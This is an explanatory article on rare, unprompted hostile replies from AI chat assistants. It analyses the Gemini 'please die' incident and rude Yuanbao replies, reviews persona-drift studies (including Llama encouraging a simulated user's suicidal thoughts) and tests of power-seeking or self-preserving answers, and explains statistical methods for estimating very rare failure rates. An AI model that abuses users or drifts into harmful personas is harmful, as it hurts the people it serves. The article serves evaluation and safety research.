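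The same user reported that waiting briefly or switching accounts fixed the problem. If the model, settings and filters are the same, an identical context has the same elicitation probability on every account, so one of those may have differed or changed. Google was making changes, since it told Al-Sibai it had acted to prevent similar outputs. The fix could also have been luck. If q were 30%, three polite replies in a row would happen about a third of the time, and someone who had just switched accounts would naturally credit the switch.

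Google described the incident as "isolated", which is a claim about how many people it affected, and "specific to this conversation", which is a claim about its cause. The second would be a strong finding if it were based on reruns of the conversation, but Google didn't say how it knew.

### Guesses about the trigger

Several people tried to work out what in the chat triggered Gemini's hostile reply. The log, Google's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults*, helps a little with judging their ideas. Before that reply, Reddy had pasted seven quiz questions, three of them true-or-false, and Gemini had answered them all normally. The last message was different because it ran two questions together, with "Question 16 (1 point)" and the stray word "Listen" between them.

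The contributor to *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die* who approved of the reply guessed that this leftover text had revealed that the questions came from an online test. But earlier messages had also contained labels such as "Question 5 options" and got ordinary answers. The awkward join between two questions is a better candidate because it was new. A muddled message could have left Gemini without one obviously right way to begin, which would make unlikely openings more probable. No published test supports this explanation either.

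Commenters in *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested two other explanations. One was that the chat resembled a science-fiction plot in which a person pesters an AI with repetitive questions until it snaps, and that post-training hadn't suppressed this character enough. The other was that the quiz was partly about abuse and Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse.

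The conversation may have contributed. Three of the earlier questions offered verbal intimidation as a possible answer, and Reddy had pasted in a passage that described emotional abuse as insulting, humiliating or threatening someone. The message he received fits that description. However, the last two questions weren't about abuse, and Gemini had already answered several questions about abuse without being abusive.

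Reruns could test each conjecture. An engineer could delete the stray page text, separate the two questions, replace elder abuse with gardening, or cut out the repetitive middle of the chat, and see which edit made the hostile replies stop. If q was near one half, 20 reruns of each version would be plenty. If it was 1 in 1,000, each edited version would need about 3,000 reruns without a hostile reply before anyone could say the edit had helped. Google has long since replaced the model, so only Google could run these tests now, and only if it kept a copy.

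### Do assistants go wrong in long conversations?

The abusive reply to Reddy came about 20 prompts in, so people have suspected that the length of the chat played a part. Researchers have studied a related problem, persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the character its developers gave it. None of the studies below measured unprompted insults.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside the models. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and for each role recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for role-playing replies from the average for ordinary assistant replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how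 closely the model is keeping to its usual character. When they repeated the analysis with personality traits, traits like "calm" and "methodical" fell at the assistant's end of the main scale, and traits like "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

Stronger models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one case study, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

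The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on the length of the conversation. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests to explain, edit or complete a definite task kept the model in character, while emotional confessions and demands that it describe its own experience pulled it away.

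This counts somewhat against drift as an explanation for the two best-known cases. Reddy was asking for quiz answers and rewritten paragraphs, and Jianghan wanted code fixed. Both kinds of request are among those that kept the models steady. But 100 conversations per subject show only average behaviour, and a failure that happens once in a million chats would almost certainly not appear among them.

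Lu and colleagues also tested whether models behave worse when they are further from the assistant character. They started 2,750 conversations in different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply lay from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model answered the harmful question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. A model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. So drifting away from the assistant makes bad behaviour more likely but not certain.

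Coding may be less safe in much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in sessions with coding agents, one of which ran to 9,643 steps, and found it in models from several of the ten organisations it covered. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift mainly affected tone and how the model described itself. Compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a session with a summary, didn't reliably undo it, but a single reminder of the intended character largely did. Jianghan's two hours of debugging were probably far shorter than the 9,643-step session, and a change of tone is much milder than a reply like "get lost".

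Other research concerns models that stop following their instructions as a conversation goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) in which Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, chatting with a copy of itself, drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. According to the review *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), the suggested reason is that the system instructions have less influence as they become a smaller part of the growing context. The review also describes models that forget what users told them to do and return to their default way of answering. A well-trained assistant is polite by default, so forgetting could just as easily make a chat milder. It would be a danger mainly where a company relies on its system instructions to keep the assistant civil.

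Hostile replies would also tend to turn up in long chats by chance, because long chats contain most of the replies. Suppose half of all conversations have one reply and half have 20. About 90% of all replies then come after the first turn, so if every reply were equally risky, about 90% of hostile replies would too. Three incidents that all happened after several exchanges are therefore about what we should expect, even if length does no harm. A company could check for a real effect by comparing the turn numbers of its hostile replies with those of all its replies. If hostile replies come later than the rest, length or something that goes with it is raising the risk.

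## How can a rate too low to observe be estimated?

A one-in-a-billion chance of a hostile reply is far too small to detect in practice by rerunning a conversation or sampling ordinary traffic, so researchers have to estimate it indirectly. They need to estimate a single context's elicitation probability q, which is the chance that it produces a hostile reply. They also need to estimate how high q gets in the riskiest of the billions of contexts that users bring to an assistant, because those contexts may produce most of the hostile replies.

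Researchers have made progress on both in the past two years or so, but they tested their methods on behaviours other than hostile replies, mostly compliance with harmful requests.

### Sampling from a worse model

Suppose an engineer wants to know q for the conversation that Vidhay Reddy had with Gemini. Let x be any reply the model could write, P(x) the probability that it writes x, and h(x) a label that is 1 if x is hostile and 0 if it isn't. Then

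q = sum over all x of P(x) × h(x)

Drawing replies from the model and counting the hostile ones estimates this sum, but nearly every draw is a polite reply that adds nothing to it. Importance sampling, an old technique in statistics, draws instead from a variant of the model that is hostile much more often, then corrects for the exaggeration. If V(x) is the probability that the variant writes x, multiplying and dividing by V(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

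q = sum over all x of V(x) × [P(x) / V(x)] × h(x)

This is the average of h(x) × P(x) / V(x) over replies drawn from the variant. So the engineer draws n replies from the variant, gives each a weight w = P(x) / V(x), adds up the weights of the hostile ones and divides by n:

q ≈ (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ) / n

The estimate is right on average as long as the variant could write every hostile reply that the original could. Anyone who has both models can compute the weights, because P(x) and V(x) are products of token probabilities.

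Suppose the original writes a hostile reply to this context once in a million times and the variant does so half the time. Suppose also that each possible wording makes up the same share of hostile replies from both. Every hostile reply then has a weight of 2 in a million. About 50 of 100 replies from the variant would be hostile, so the estimate would be 50 × 2 in a million ÷ 100, or one in a million, with a typical error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need 100 million replies to be as accurate.

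Real variants fall well short of this, because their proportions never exactly match the original's and small differences multiply from token to token. If the variant gives every token of a 100-token reply a probability 5% higher than the original does, the reply's weight is 1.05^−100, or about one in 130. Another reply of the same length might have a weight above 1. When the weights differ this much, a few replies dominate the total and the estimate becomes noisy.

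Angell and colleagues used importance sampling for the harmful requests described earlier. They made a variant of each model that was less likely to refuse, then brought its behaviour back towards the original's, for instance by having the original finish replies that the variant had begun. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful reply about 95% of the time.

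Angell and colleagues also measured sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up) in two of the models, with 20 questions for each. These tests are closer to the case of hostile replies, because the questions invite bad behaviour without asking for it. One asks about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes described it as a real species. They chose leading questions because ordinary ones have a negligible chance of producing these replies, which would have left nothing to check the estimates against. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling throughout, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

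For harmful requests, the comparison with direct sampling is a weak test of estimates below one in 10,000, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure such low risks. The comparison also left out requests that drew no harmful reply in those samples, so the low-risk requests that remained were ones that had drawn a harmful reply by chance. A request with a true risk of one in 100,000 would be included only about 10% of the time, and its sampled rate would then be at least ten times too high. Some of the disagreement at the low end is therefore probably due to errors in the sampled rates.

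### Checking estimates at one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoided this problem by choosing events whose true probability they could calculate. Most of their tests estimated the probability that a particular token would appear anywhere in a passage of up to 50 tokens. A language model computes the probability of every token at every step, so they could calculate the true value accurately even for a token that never appeared.

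One study tested two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion. It trained a variant of the model for each event instead of adjusting a finished model. For tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. With GPT-2 and only 128 replies per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is too rough to compare two releases of a model, but it would easily distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion one.

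Importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as those that matter for hostile replies, at least on small models. Hostility is a harder target than a single token, because a reply can be hostile in many ways and the variant has to cover them all. Suppose that in some context the original model writes a threat 5 times in 10 million and a cold, contemptuous dismissal also 5 times in 10 million, so that q is one in a million. The variant writes threats half the time but contempt only once in a million replies. In a sample of 1,000 replies from the variant, about 500 will be threats, and the estimate will be 5 in 10 million, half the true figure. In about one such experiment in 1,000, a contemptuous reply will appear with a weight of 0.5 and make the estimate about 500 times too high. The method is still right on average, but a single run will almost certainly give an answer that is too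 low.

The engineer could not detect this problem from the sample, because the 500 threats would all have similar weights, which normally indicates a reliable estimate. Yang and colleagues show the same problem in a toy example, where most samples miss the neglected region and so make the variant look better than it is. They advise training a variant with a signal that is too broad rather than too narrow, because a broad signal wastes samples on replies that don't count, while a narrow one leaves out part of the event.

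### Estimating without a variant

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need the variant. Their method, which comes from physics simulations, starts many replies at once and pauses them at intervals. Suppose 1,000 half-written replies each stand for 0.1% of the total probability, and ten of them have taken an unpleasant turn. The software makes 500 copies of those ten and divides their combined 1% among the copies. It also keeps 500 of the other replies and divides the remaining 99% among them. The original model then continues all 1,000, and the software regroups them at the next pause. At the end, the combined probability of the hostile replies is the estimated rate.

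It is hard to tell which unfinished replies are likely to turn hostile. A judge that scores toxicity helps little early on, because a reply that turns abusive in its third sentence may begin politely. Liu and colleagues got better results by first grouping unfinished replies according to the model's internal activations, then switching to the judge's score later.

In the main test, a small story-writing model continued a story about a girl who finds a strange cabinet. About a million direct samples showed that roughly 1.2 continuations in 100,000 were toxic. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the method averaged within about 4% of that figure over 40 runs. Single runs typically varied by 2 in 100,000, which is more than the rate itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Another test used requests for hateful or harassing content on Llama-3.1-8B.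 There, this method's estimate was 16% off, compared with 44% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the model complied with those requests about 4% of the time, which isn't rare, and complying with a request for abuse isn't the same as abusing the user.

This method is attractive for studying hostility mainly because its old samples still give fairly accurate estimates when the definition changes. People may disagree about whether calling a user's request "dumb" counts as hostile, and a company might broaden its definition after running its tests. Liu and colleagues imitated this by lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate in another story from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. When they reused the old samples, methods that rely on a variant gave estimates about 60% too low, because those variants had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Estimates from the original model's samples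 were off by 1% to 14%.

### Following the trend from a worse model to the real one

Instead of reweighting replies from a variant, Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend the two models in varying proportions. They call this logit path extrapolation. At every step of a reply, the software computes both models' logits for each token and mixes them:

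blended logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × variant logit

At α = 0 this is the variant, and at α = 1 it is the original. The bad behaviour is common at low values of α, so a modest number of replies is enough to measure its rate there. Pernice and Aranguri then plot the logarithm of the rate against α, fit a straight line to the points where the rate is below 50%, and read off the line's value at α = 1.

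A choice between two words shows why a straight line might work. Suppose the hostile word from the discussion of temperature, which is 12 logits behind the polite one in the original model, is 2 ahead in the variant. In the blend, its lead is 2 − 14α, so its odds are exp(2 − 14α). When the odds are small, the logarithm of its probability is almost exactly the straight line 2 − 14α. At α = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, its probability is 10.0%, 2.7% and 0.67%, all easy to measure. Extending a line through the logarithms of these probabilities to α = 1 gives 7.9 in a million, compared with a true value of 6.1 in a million. A full reply involves many such choices, and the total probability of all hostile replies needn't follow a straight line. Pernice and Aranguri found that it roughly did for the prompts they tried, but warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

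They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a standard set of 200 harmful requests. Among the requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, they tried to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling.

The 30-fold saving applies to sorting requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each one's risk accurately. The method also beat only a version of importance sampling that drew replies straight from the weakened model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. Still, it uses no importance weights, so an occasional enormous weight can't distort its estimates. A company could also apply it to a whole conversation, or to any other test with a yes-or-no result.

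### From one context to all of them

Even if we knew q exactly for Reddy's conversation, we would not know how common such conversations are. Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version of this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They fed random text to language models with one, two or four layers, used greedy decoding, and tried to estimate how often the model would choose a particular token next. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

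Importance sampling again did best, this time with inputs chosen to make the token more likely. A second approach, activation extrapolation, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculated how much of it lay in the region that would produce the token. It did better than direct sampling.

ARC is still interested in the second approach because it doesn't require anyone to find an example. A model could, for instance, output a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but estimating how often that code occurs is easy if its digits behave like random ones. A hostile reply whose trigger nobody can find would pose a similar problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work in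 trained language models, using a sampling technique from statistical physics. Wu and Hilton's experiments are far from a chat product, though, because their inputs were mostly nonsense and they estimated the probability of single tokens, which a company could block.

### Forecasting the riskiest context

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from contexts like those a product will receive and use the riskiest ones in a small test to predict the riskiest ones in a large deployment. For each context they take the elicitation probability q and turn it into a score:

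s = −log(−log q)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with q, from −2.63 at one in a million to −2.22 at one in 10,000, and has no upper limit. Any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should often follow a simple pattern. If S(s) is the share of contexts that score above s, then for high scores the logarithm of S(s) is roughly a straight line:

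log S(s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer contexts reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one context in n exceeds, and s(n) the corresponding score. Q(n) is a good guess at the risk of the riskiest context among n. By definition the share of contexts above s(n) is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b

Since log(1/n) = −log n, this rearranges to

s(n) = −(log n + b) / a

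Jones and colleagues print the last line with log n − b, apparently a slip in the sign. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give it as above. Undoing the score then gives

−log Q(n) = exp(b/a) × n^(1/a)

so every tenfold increase in the number of contexts multiplies −log Q by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is less than 1.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 contexts and finds that the top 1% start at a risk of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. The values of −log Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. For the line, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. Multiplying −log Q by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in rarity gives the forecasts.

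| Number of contexts | −log Q | Risk of the riskiest context | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million | test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.22% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |
| 2.5 billion | 0.69 | 50% | forecast |

With the printed sign, the riskiest of 100,000 contexts would come out at 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

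The line also gives an estimate of the per-reply probability p, since p is the average of q over all contexts. In this example p is about 1.3 in a million, and about nine tenths of it comes from the riskiest 0.1% of contexts. A test of 1,000 contexts would include about one of these high-risk contexts, and sampling each context once would almost certainly produce no bad replies. At 2.5 billion replies a day, the product would produce around 3,300 bad replies daily.

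A real forecast uses the ten highest scores in the test, not two round numbers, and needs a value of q for each context, which the single-context methods can estimate. Jones and colleagues mostly used a substitute that takes less computation, the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model can compute without sampling. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to make similar forecasts. They split 7,725 rewordings of their harmful requests at random, and the estimates from 30% of them predicted the risk in the other 70% well. However, rewordings of nearly every request must have fallen in both groups, so the test contained the same kinds of request as the traffic it was supposed to predict.

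### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, some with as few as 100 requests, the share was 72%. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

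They also tested whether a model would pick power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. The instructions gave the model jobs in areas such as sales or medicine and didn't try to trick it, so the test was more like ordinary use. However, picking one of two answers is much simpler than writing an unprovoked insult.

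None of these tests extended the line by more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic for very rare behaviour, because a small error in the slope compounds with every factor of ten. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 contexts, the top 1% start at a risk of one in a trillion and the top 0.1% at one in 100 billion. The multiplying factor is then 0.917, and the estimated risk for the riskiest of 2.5 billion contexts is about one in 2 million. If the true factor were 0.85, that risk would be about one in 7,700, or about 260 times higher.

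Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the paper, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how the method could fail. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, and measurements taken above that layer don't reveal it.

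Schwarzer and Niekum worked out when the forecast fails. Noise in the highest few test scores tends to make it too high. If the true tail isn't straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. The dangerous case is when the test misses a rare kind of context that is far riskier than the rest, because the line then describes only the ordinary contexts and the forecast can be far too low. If such contexts make up one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time, while a day's traffic of 2.5 billion will contain 250,000.

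They also ran the closest thing to a test on hostility. They took 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and calculated the chance that each of eleven open models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, would begin its reply with an offensive word. With only 44 prompts in the test, the forecast was too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 for one of the smaller Gemma models to a factor of 246 for the largest, with no consistent trend by model size.

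These results show the risk of relying on small tests more than they measure hostility, because the users had often been offensive first, and an offensive opening word may be a quotation or part of something the user asked for. The direction of the error also varied with test size. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-0.6B and a similar score, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000.

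They propose training the model until its riskiest contexts follow the line. A version of this training that changed Qwen3-0.6B as little as possible cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. An earlier attempt on the same kind of prompts also improved the forecasts, but the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, so a forecast can evidently become more accurate for reasons unrelated to safety.

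### What a study of hostile replies would need

No published study appears to apply any of these methods to unprompted hostility. The experiments cover compliance with harmful requests, sycophancy, hallucination, toxic stories, multiple-choice answers and single words. A company could adapt the methods, but hostility would raise some problems of its own.

The variant would have to be different, because weakening a model's refusals makes it more likely to help with a harmful request, but a question about grandparents contains nothing to refuse. The variant would need a general tendency to be unpleasant to the user, which would make it closer to the variants that Angell and colleagues built for sycophancy. It would also have to be unpleasant in many ways. A variant modelled on the message to Reddy might write plenty of threats but rarely tell a programmer to "get lost", and the estimate would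 then miss most of what happened to Yuanbao's users.

The judge's false alarms would inflate the estimate, as they do in ordinary traffic, but correcting for them would take far less work here. The judge might mark 500 of 1,000 replies from the variant, and a person could read those in about four hours. Checking the replies with the largest weights first would catch most of the error, because a false alarm on a reply that the original often writes gets a large weight.

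The weights would also have to reflect the product's real settings. If the product discards unlikely tokens before sampling, a reply that contains a discarded token has zero probability and should get zero weight. An estimate that ignored this truncation could be much too high. An estimate could also be too low, because it assumes the model is running as intended and would not account for faulty updates like the ones described earlier.

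The 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations that OpenAI sampled would be a natural first source of contexts, since they came from real traffic and include long chats. Estimating q for 100,000 of them with 500 replies each would take 50 million replies, about 2% of a day's traffic at the mid-2025 level. The engineers could avoid generating most of those replies by stopping early on contexts that look safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest, because the forecast uses only the highest scores. Forecasting from 100,000 contexts to 2.5 billion would still mean extending the line by a factor of 25,000.

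In the hypothetical coin-flip product, one context in 500 million has an even chance of drawing an insult, so even a good sample of 700,000 conversations would almost certainly include no such context. Engineers would have to look for these contexts on purpose, perhaps by varying known incidents, with repeated requests to redo a picture or two quiz questions pasted together. They could then estimate q for each variation, but they would need the logs to find out how often users write anything similar.

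Importance sampling and logit path extrapolation need the model's token probabilities and a variant of the model, and Liu and colleagues' method works best with the model's internal activations. Outsiders can't get these for the models behind Gemini, ChatGPT or Yuanbao, but they could use all three methods on an open model. That would show whether the methods work for hostility, though the result wouldn't transfer to a commercial assistant. Researchers could find polite conversations in which the model's estimated chance of a hostile reply is around one in 100,000, then sample 10 million replies to each directly. If the estimate were right, about 100 of the replies to each conversation would be hostile.

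## Why does the public see only the worst replies, and what does that hide?

Outsiders can't run most of these estimation methods on a commercial assistant, so the public learns about hostile replies almost entirely from cases that make the news. Those cases are a tiny part of the total, and they are unusual because people pass on what shocks them. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely to be picked than others.

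### From a reply to a headline

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, keep a record and get that record to a person who reports it. The database's editors or software then have to pick up the report, and it has to fit their definition of an incident. Biases at each stage multiply. The paper's examples of incidents most likely to get through include an American chatbot that produces a shocking output, goes viral and draws a public statement from its maker, which is almost exactly what happened with Gemini.

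The public may never see a hostile reply. The product's filter may block it. The user may skim past a snide remark in a long answer, or close the window without saving anything. A user who does save the reply may have no audience, or may not want to show strangers the rest of the chat. According to TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?*, Vidhay Reddy's log went viral only after his sister posted it. Someone who was alone when they got the same message might not have told anyone.

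Timing also affects which replies get public attention. Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, reports that Yuanbao's replies on social media drew attention in December because they were so personable that people suspected staff were writing them. People had therefore already heard about Yuanbao's replies when it gave a rude one in January.

Journalists who cover one case tend to hear about more. In early 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney. According to *AI Gossip* (2025), friends and readers then routinely sent Roose screenshots of chatbots that seemed unusually hostile toward him. Most of them presumably wouldn't have sent him anything a year earlier, however rude their chatbots had been.

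### What people click on and share

Experiments on headlines give some idea of how much negativity helps a story attract clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 tests in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

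These effects are small. The average click rate was 1.39%, so five more negative words would raise it to about 1.56%. But the tests compared headlines for the same story, so they don't measure how many more clicks a story about a chatbot wishing a user dead gets than a routine story about software. They also counted only clicks, though Robertson and colleagues cite earlier studies, mostly correlational, that link negative language to more sharing and faster spread.

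In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) analyzed 43,932 headlines and found that the effects of negative wording and language about group identity add together. A headline about a machine telling a human to die arguably has both.

People also share AI failures because they find them funny. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) looked at how online communities respond to harmful output from companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner. Humour and entertainment was the largest theme in the responses, accounting for over a quarter of the topics. Much of that output was sexual and not hostile to the user, but the finding suggests why a chatbot telling a programmer to "get lost" might be shared as widely as one telling a user to die. A cold, dull put-down is neither frightening nor funny, so it is probably rarely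 shared.

The most important number here is the share of hostile replies that become widely known, and no published study appears to have measured it.

### One story a year

An invented example shows how much that share matters. If one in a billion replies from the product in earlier sections were hostile, its 2.5 billion replies a day would include about 910 hostile ones a year. If users posted one in 50 of those, and one in 20 of the posts spread widely, about 18 would appear online each year and the general public would hear of about one.

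With an average of 0.91 stories a year, about four years in ten would have none and nearly one in four would have two or more. Someone who saw no stories last year and two this year might conclude that the assistant had become nastier, although it had not changed.

Working backwards from stories to the per-reply probability is much harder. If N is the number of replies in a year, p the chance that one is hostile and v the chance that a hostile reply becomes a story, then

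expected stories = N × p × v

and so

p = stories / (N × v)

The table shows what one story a year would imply for different values of v.

| Chance that a hostile reply becomes a story (v) | Hostile replies per year | Per-reply probability (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 91 | 91 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 910 | 910 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 9,100 | 9,100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 91,000 | 91,000 | 1 in 10 million |

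All four rows fit the same public record, but their estimates of p differ by a factor of 1,000. Chance adds more uncertainty, because one story in a year is compatible, at the 95% level, with a long-run average anywhere from one story in 40 years to between five and six a year.

The bottom row is harder to believe than the others, since it would mean that 250 people a day receive abuse but only one case a year attracts attention. That is still possible if most of the abuse is mild. At one in a million, the highest rate considered earlier, there would be more than 900,000 hostile replies a year for each story, which seems very unlikely unless nearly all are too mild to be worth posting. The number of stories therefore puts a rough upper limit on how common severe abuse is, but it is very weak evidence of how common rudeness is.

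The same problem affects comparisons between products. Two Yuanbao cases reached the English-language press within about two months, but that doesn't show that Yuanbao is ruder than Gemini or ChatGPT. The products have different users, who post on different platforms read by different journalists, so v could easily differ tenfold between them.

### The worst of 900

Even if the public hears about the right number of cases, it hears about the wrong kind. Suppose someone could score how severe each hostile reply is, and that the scores follow an exponential distribution, in which mild cases are common and each further step in severity is rarer by a constant factor. If the average severity is μ, the share of hostile replies with a severity above s is

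exp(−s/μ)

Among n hostile replies, the expected number above s is n × exp(−s/μ). This falls to one when

s = μ × ln n

With n = 910, that is 6.8 times the average severity. The worst reply is on average slightly more severe, at μ × (ln n + 0.577), or 7.4 times the average, because in some years it is far more severe than the rest. The median hostile reply has a severity of 0.69μ, so the worst of the year is on average more than ten times as severe as a typical one.

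The worst reply may not reach the news. If severity had no effect on which 18 users posted, the worst of their replies would, on average, be about 3.5 times as severe as the overall average. Severity surely does affect who posts, so under these assumptions a viral reply should be between 3.5 and 7.4 times as severe as the average.

The exponential shape is a guess, and there is no agreed unit for severity. If severity had a firm ceiling, with replies spread evenly below it, the worst of 900 would be only about twice as bad as the average. If the tail were heavier than the exponential, the worst would be more than seven times as bad. In each case, the replies that go viral are not typical of hostile replies. If 909 other people also received hostile replies, most of them probably got something like Yuanbao's "get lost", or milder, rather than a death wish like the one sent to Reddy.

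The worst hostile reply also gets more severe as traffic grows, even if the model stays the same. Ten times as many hostile replies would add 2.3μ to the expected severity of the worst one. Going from 2.5 billion to 4.4 billion replies a day would add about 0.6μ.

A company that tests its filter on famous hostile replies will learn how well the filter catches dramatic threats, but may not notice that it misses subtle contempt.

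### Is the screenshot genuine?

Some of the cases that spread aren't hostile replies at all. In *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026) point out that a screenshot captures only what is visible on a page and loses the context around it. They studied screenshots of social media posts, which people crop, annotate and sometimes invent. A fake made as a joke can also reach people who don't know it's a joke. The same is true of chat screenshots.

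Fake replies are a real problem for AI companies. In *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 blog post about its AI search summaries of the same name, Google complained of "a large number of faked screenshots". Some implied that it had given dangerous answers about depression, but Google wrote that those answers never appeared. The Quartz article that reported this denial also listed, as a real case, a summary advising a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge.

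Google suggested that people who see a screenshot of a bad answer run the search themselves. That works for a repeatable error, but one polite answer is almost no evidence that a rare hostile reply didn't happen. A reader who gets a polite answer might well call a genuine screenshot a fake. Insults that come up repeatedly are easier to confirm and so more likely to be believed, which is another reason the public mainly sees conversations that were likely to produce a hostile reply.

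Disputes over cropped screenshots are harder to settle than disputes over fabricated ones, because the visible part is real. When the Guardian published an investigation of misleading health advice in Google's summaries, Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal. That dispute was about medical accuracy, but a company could make the same reply about an insult.

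Other viral replies are complete and genuine, but users asked for them. NDTV's *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me* covered a widely shared screenshot in which Anthropic's Claude gave a menacing answer to the request "tell me your darkest secret". The user had asked for something dark, and the answer didn't insult or threaten them, so it isn't hostile by the definition used here.

A shared link is better evidence than a screenshot because the company's own site displays the chat, but it can still leave out part of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link can contain only a single response. Gemini users can also share one prompt and its response, according to Google's help page.

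The theory that Reddy had built a Gem, one of Gemini's custom personas, to produce the abuse is probably wrong, assuming the rules on that page also applied in November 2024. A shared chat made with a Gem carries the Gem's name, and other people can't continue it, but people did continue Reddy's chat.

Readers of a shared chat might not be able to rule out hidden instructions. *Gemini AI*, a post by the search-marketing software company SEOZoom, describes how its technology chief, Giuseppe Liguori, told Gemini to make false statements in an aggressive tone, then used a bug to remove the instruction before sharing the chat. In the shared version, Gemini seemed to turn hostile by itself. Liguori suspects that Reddy's chat was made this way, but his experiment shows only that someone could have done it. The post gives no evidence that Reddy did, and Google, which had the logs, never accused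 him of it.

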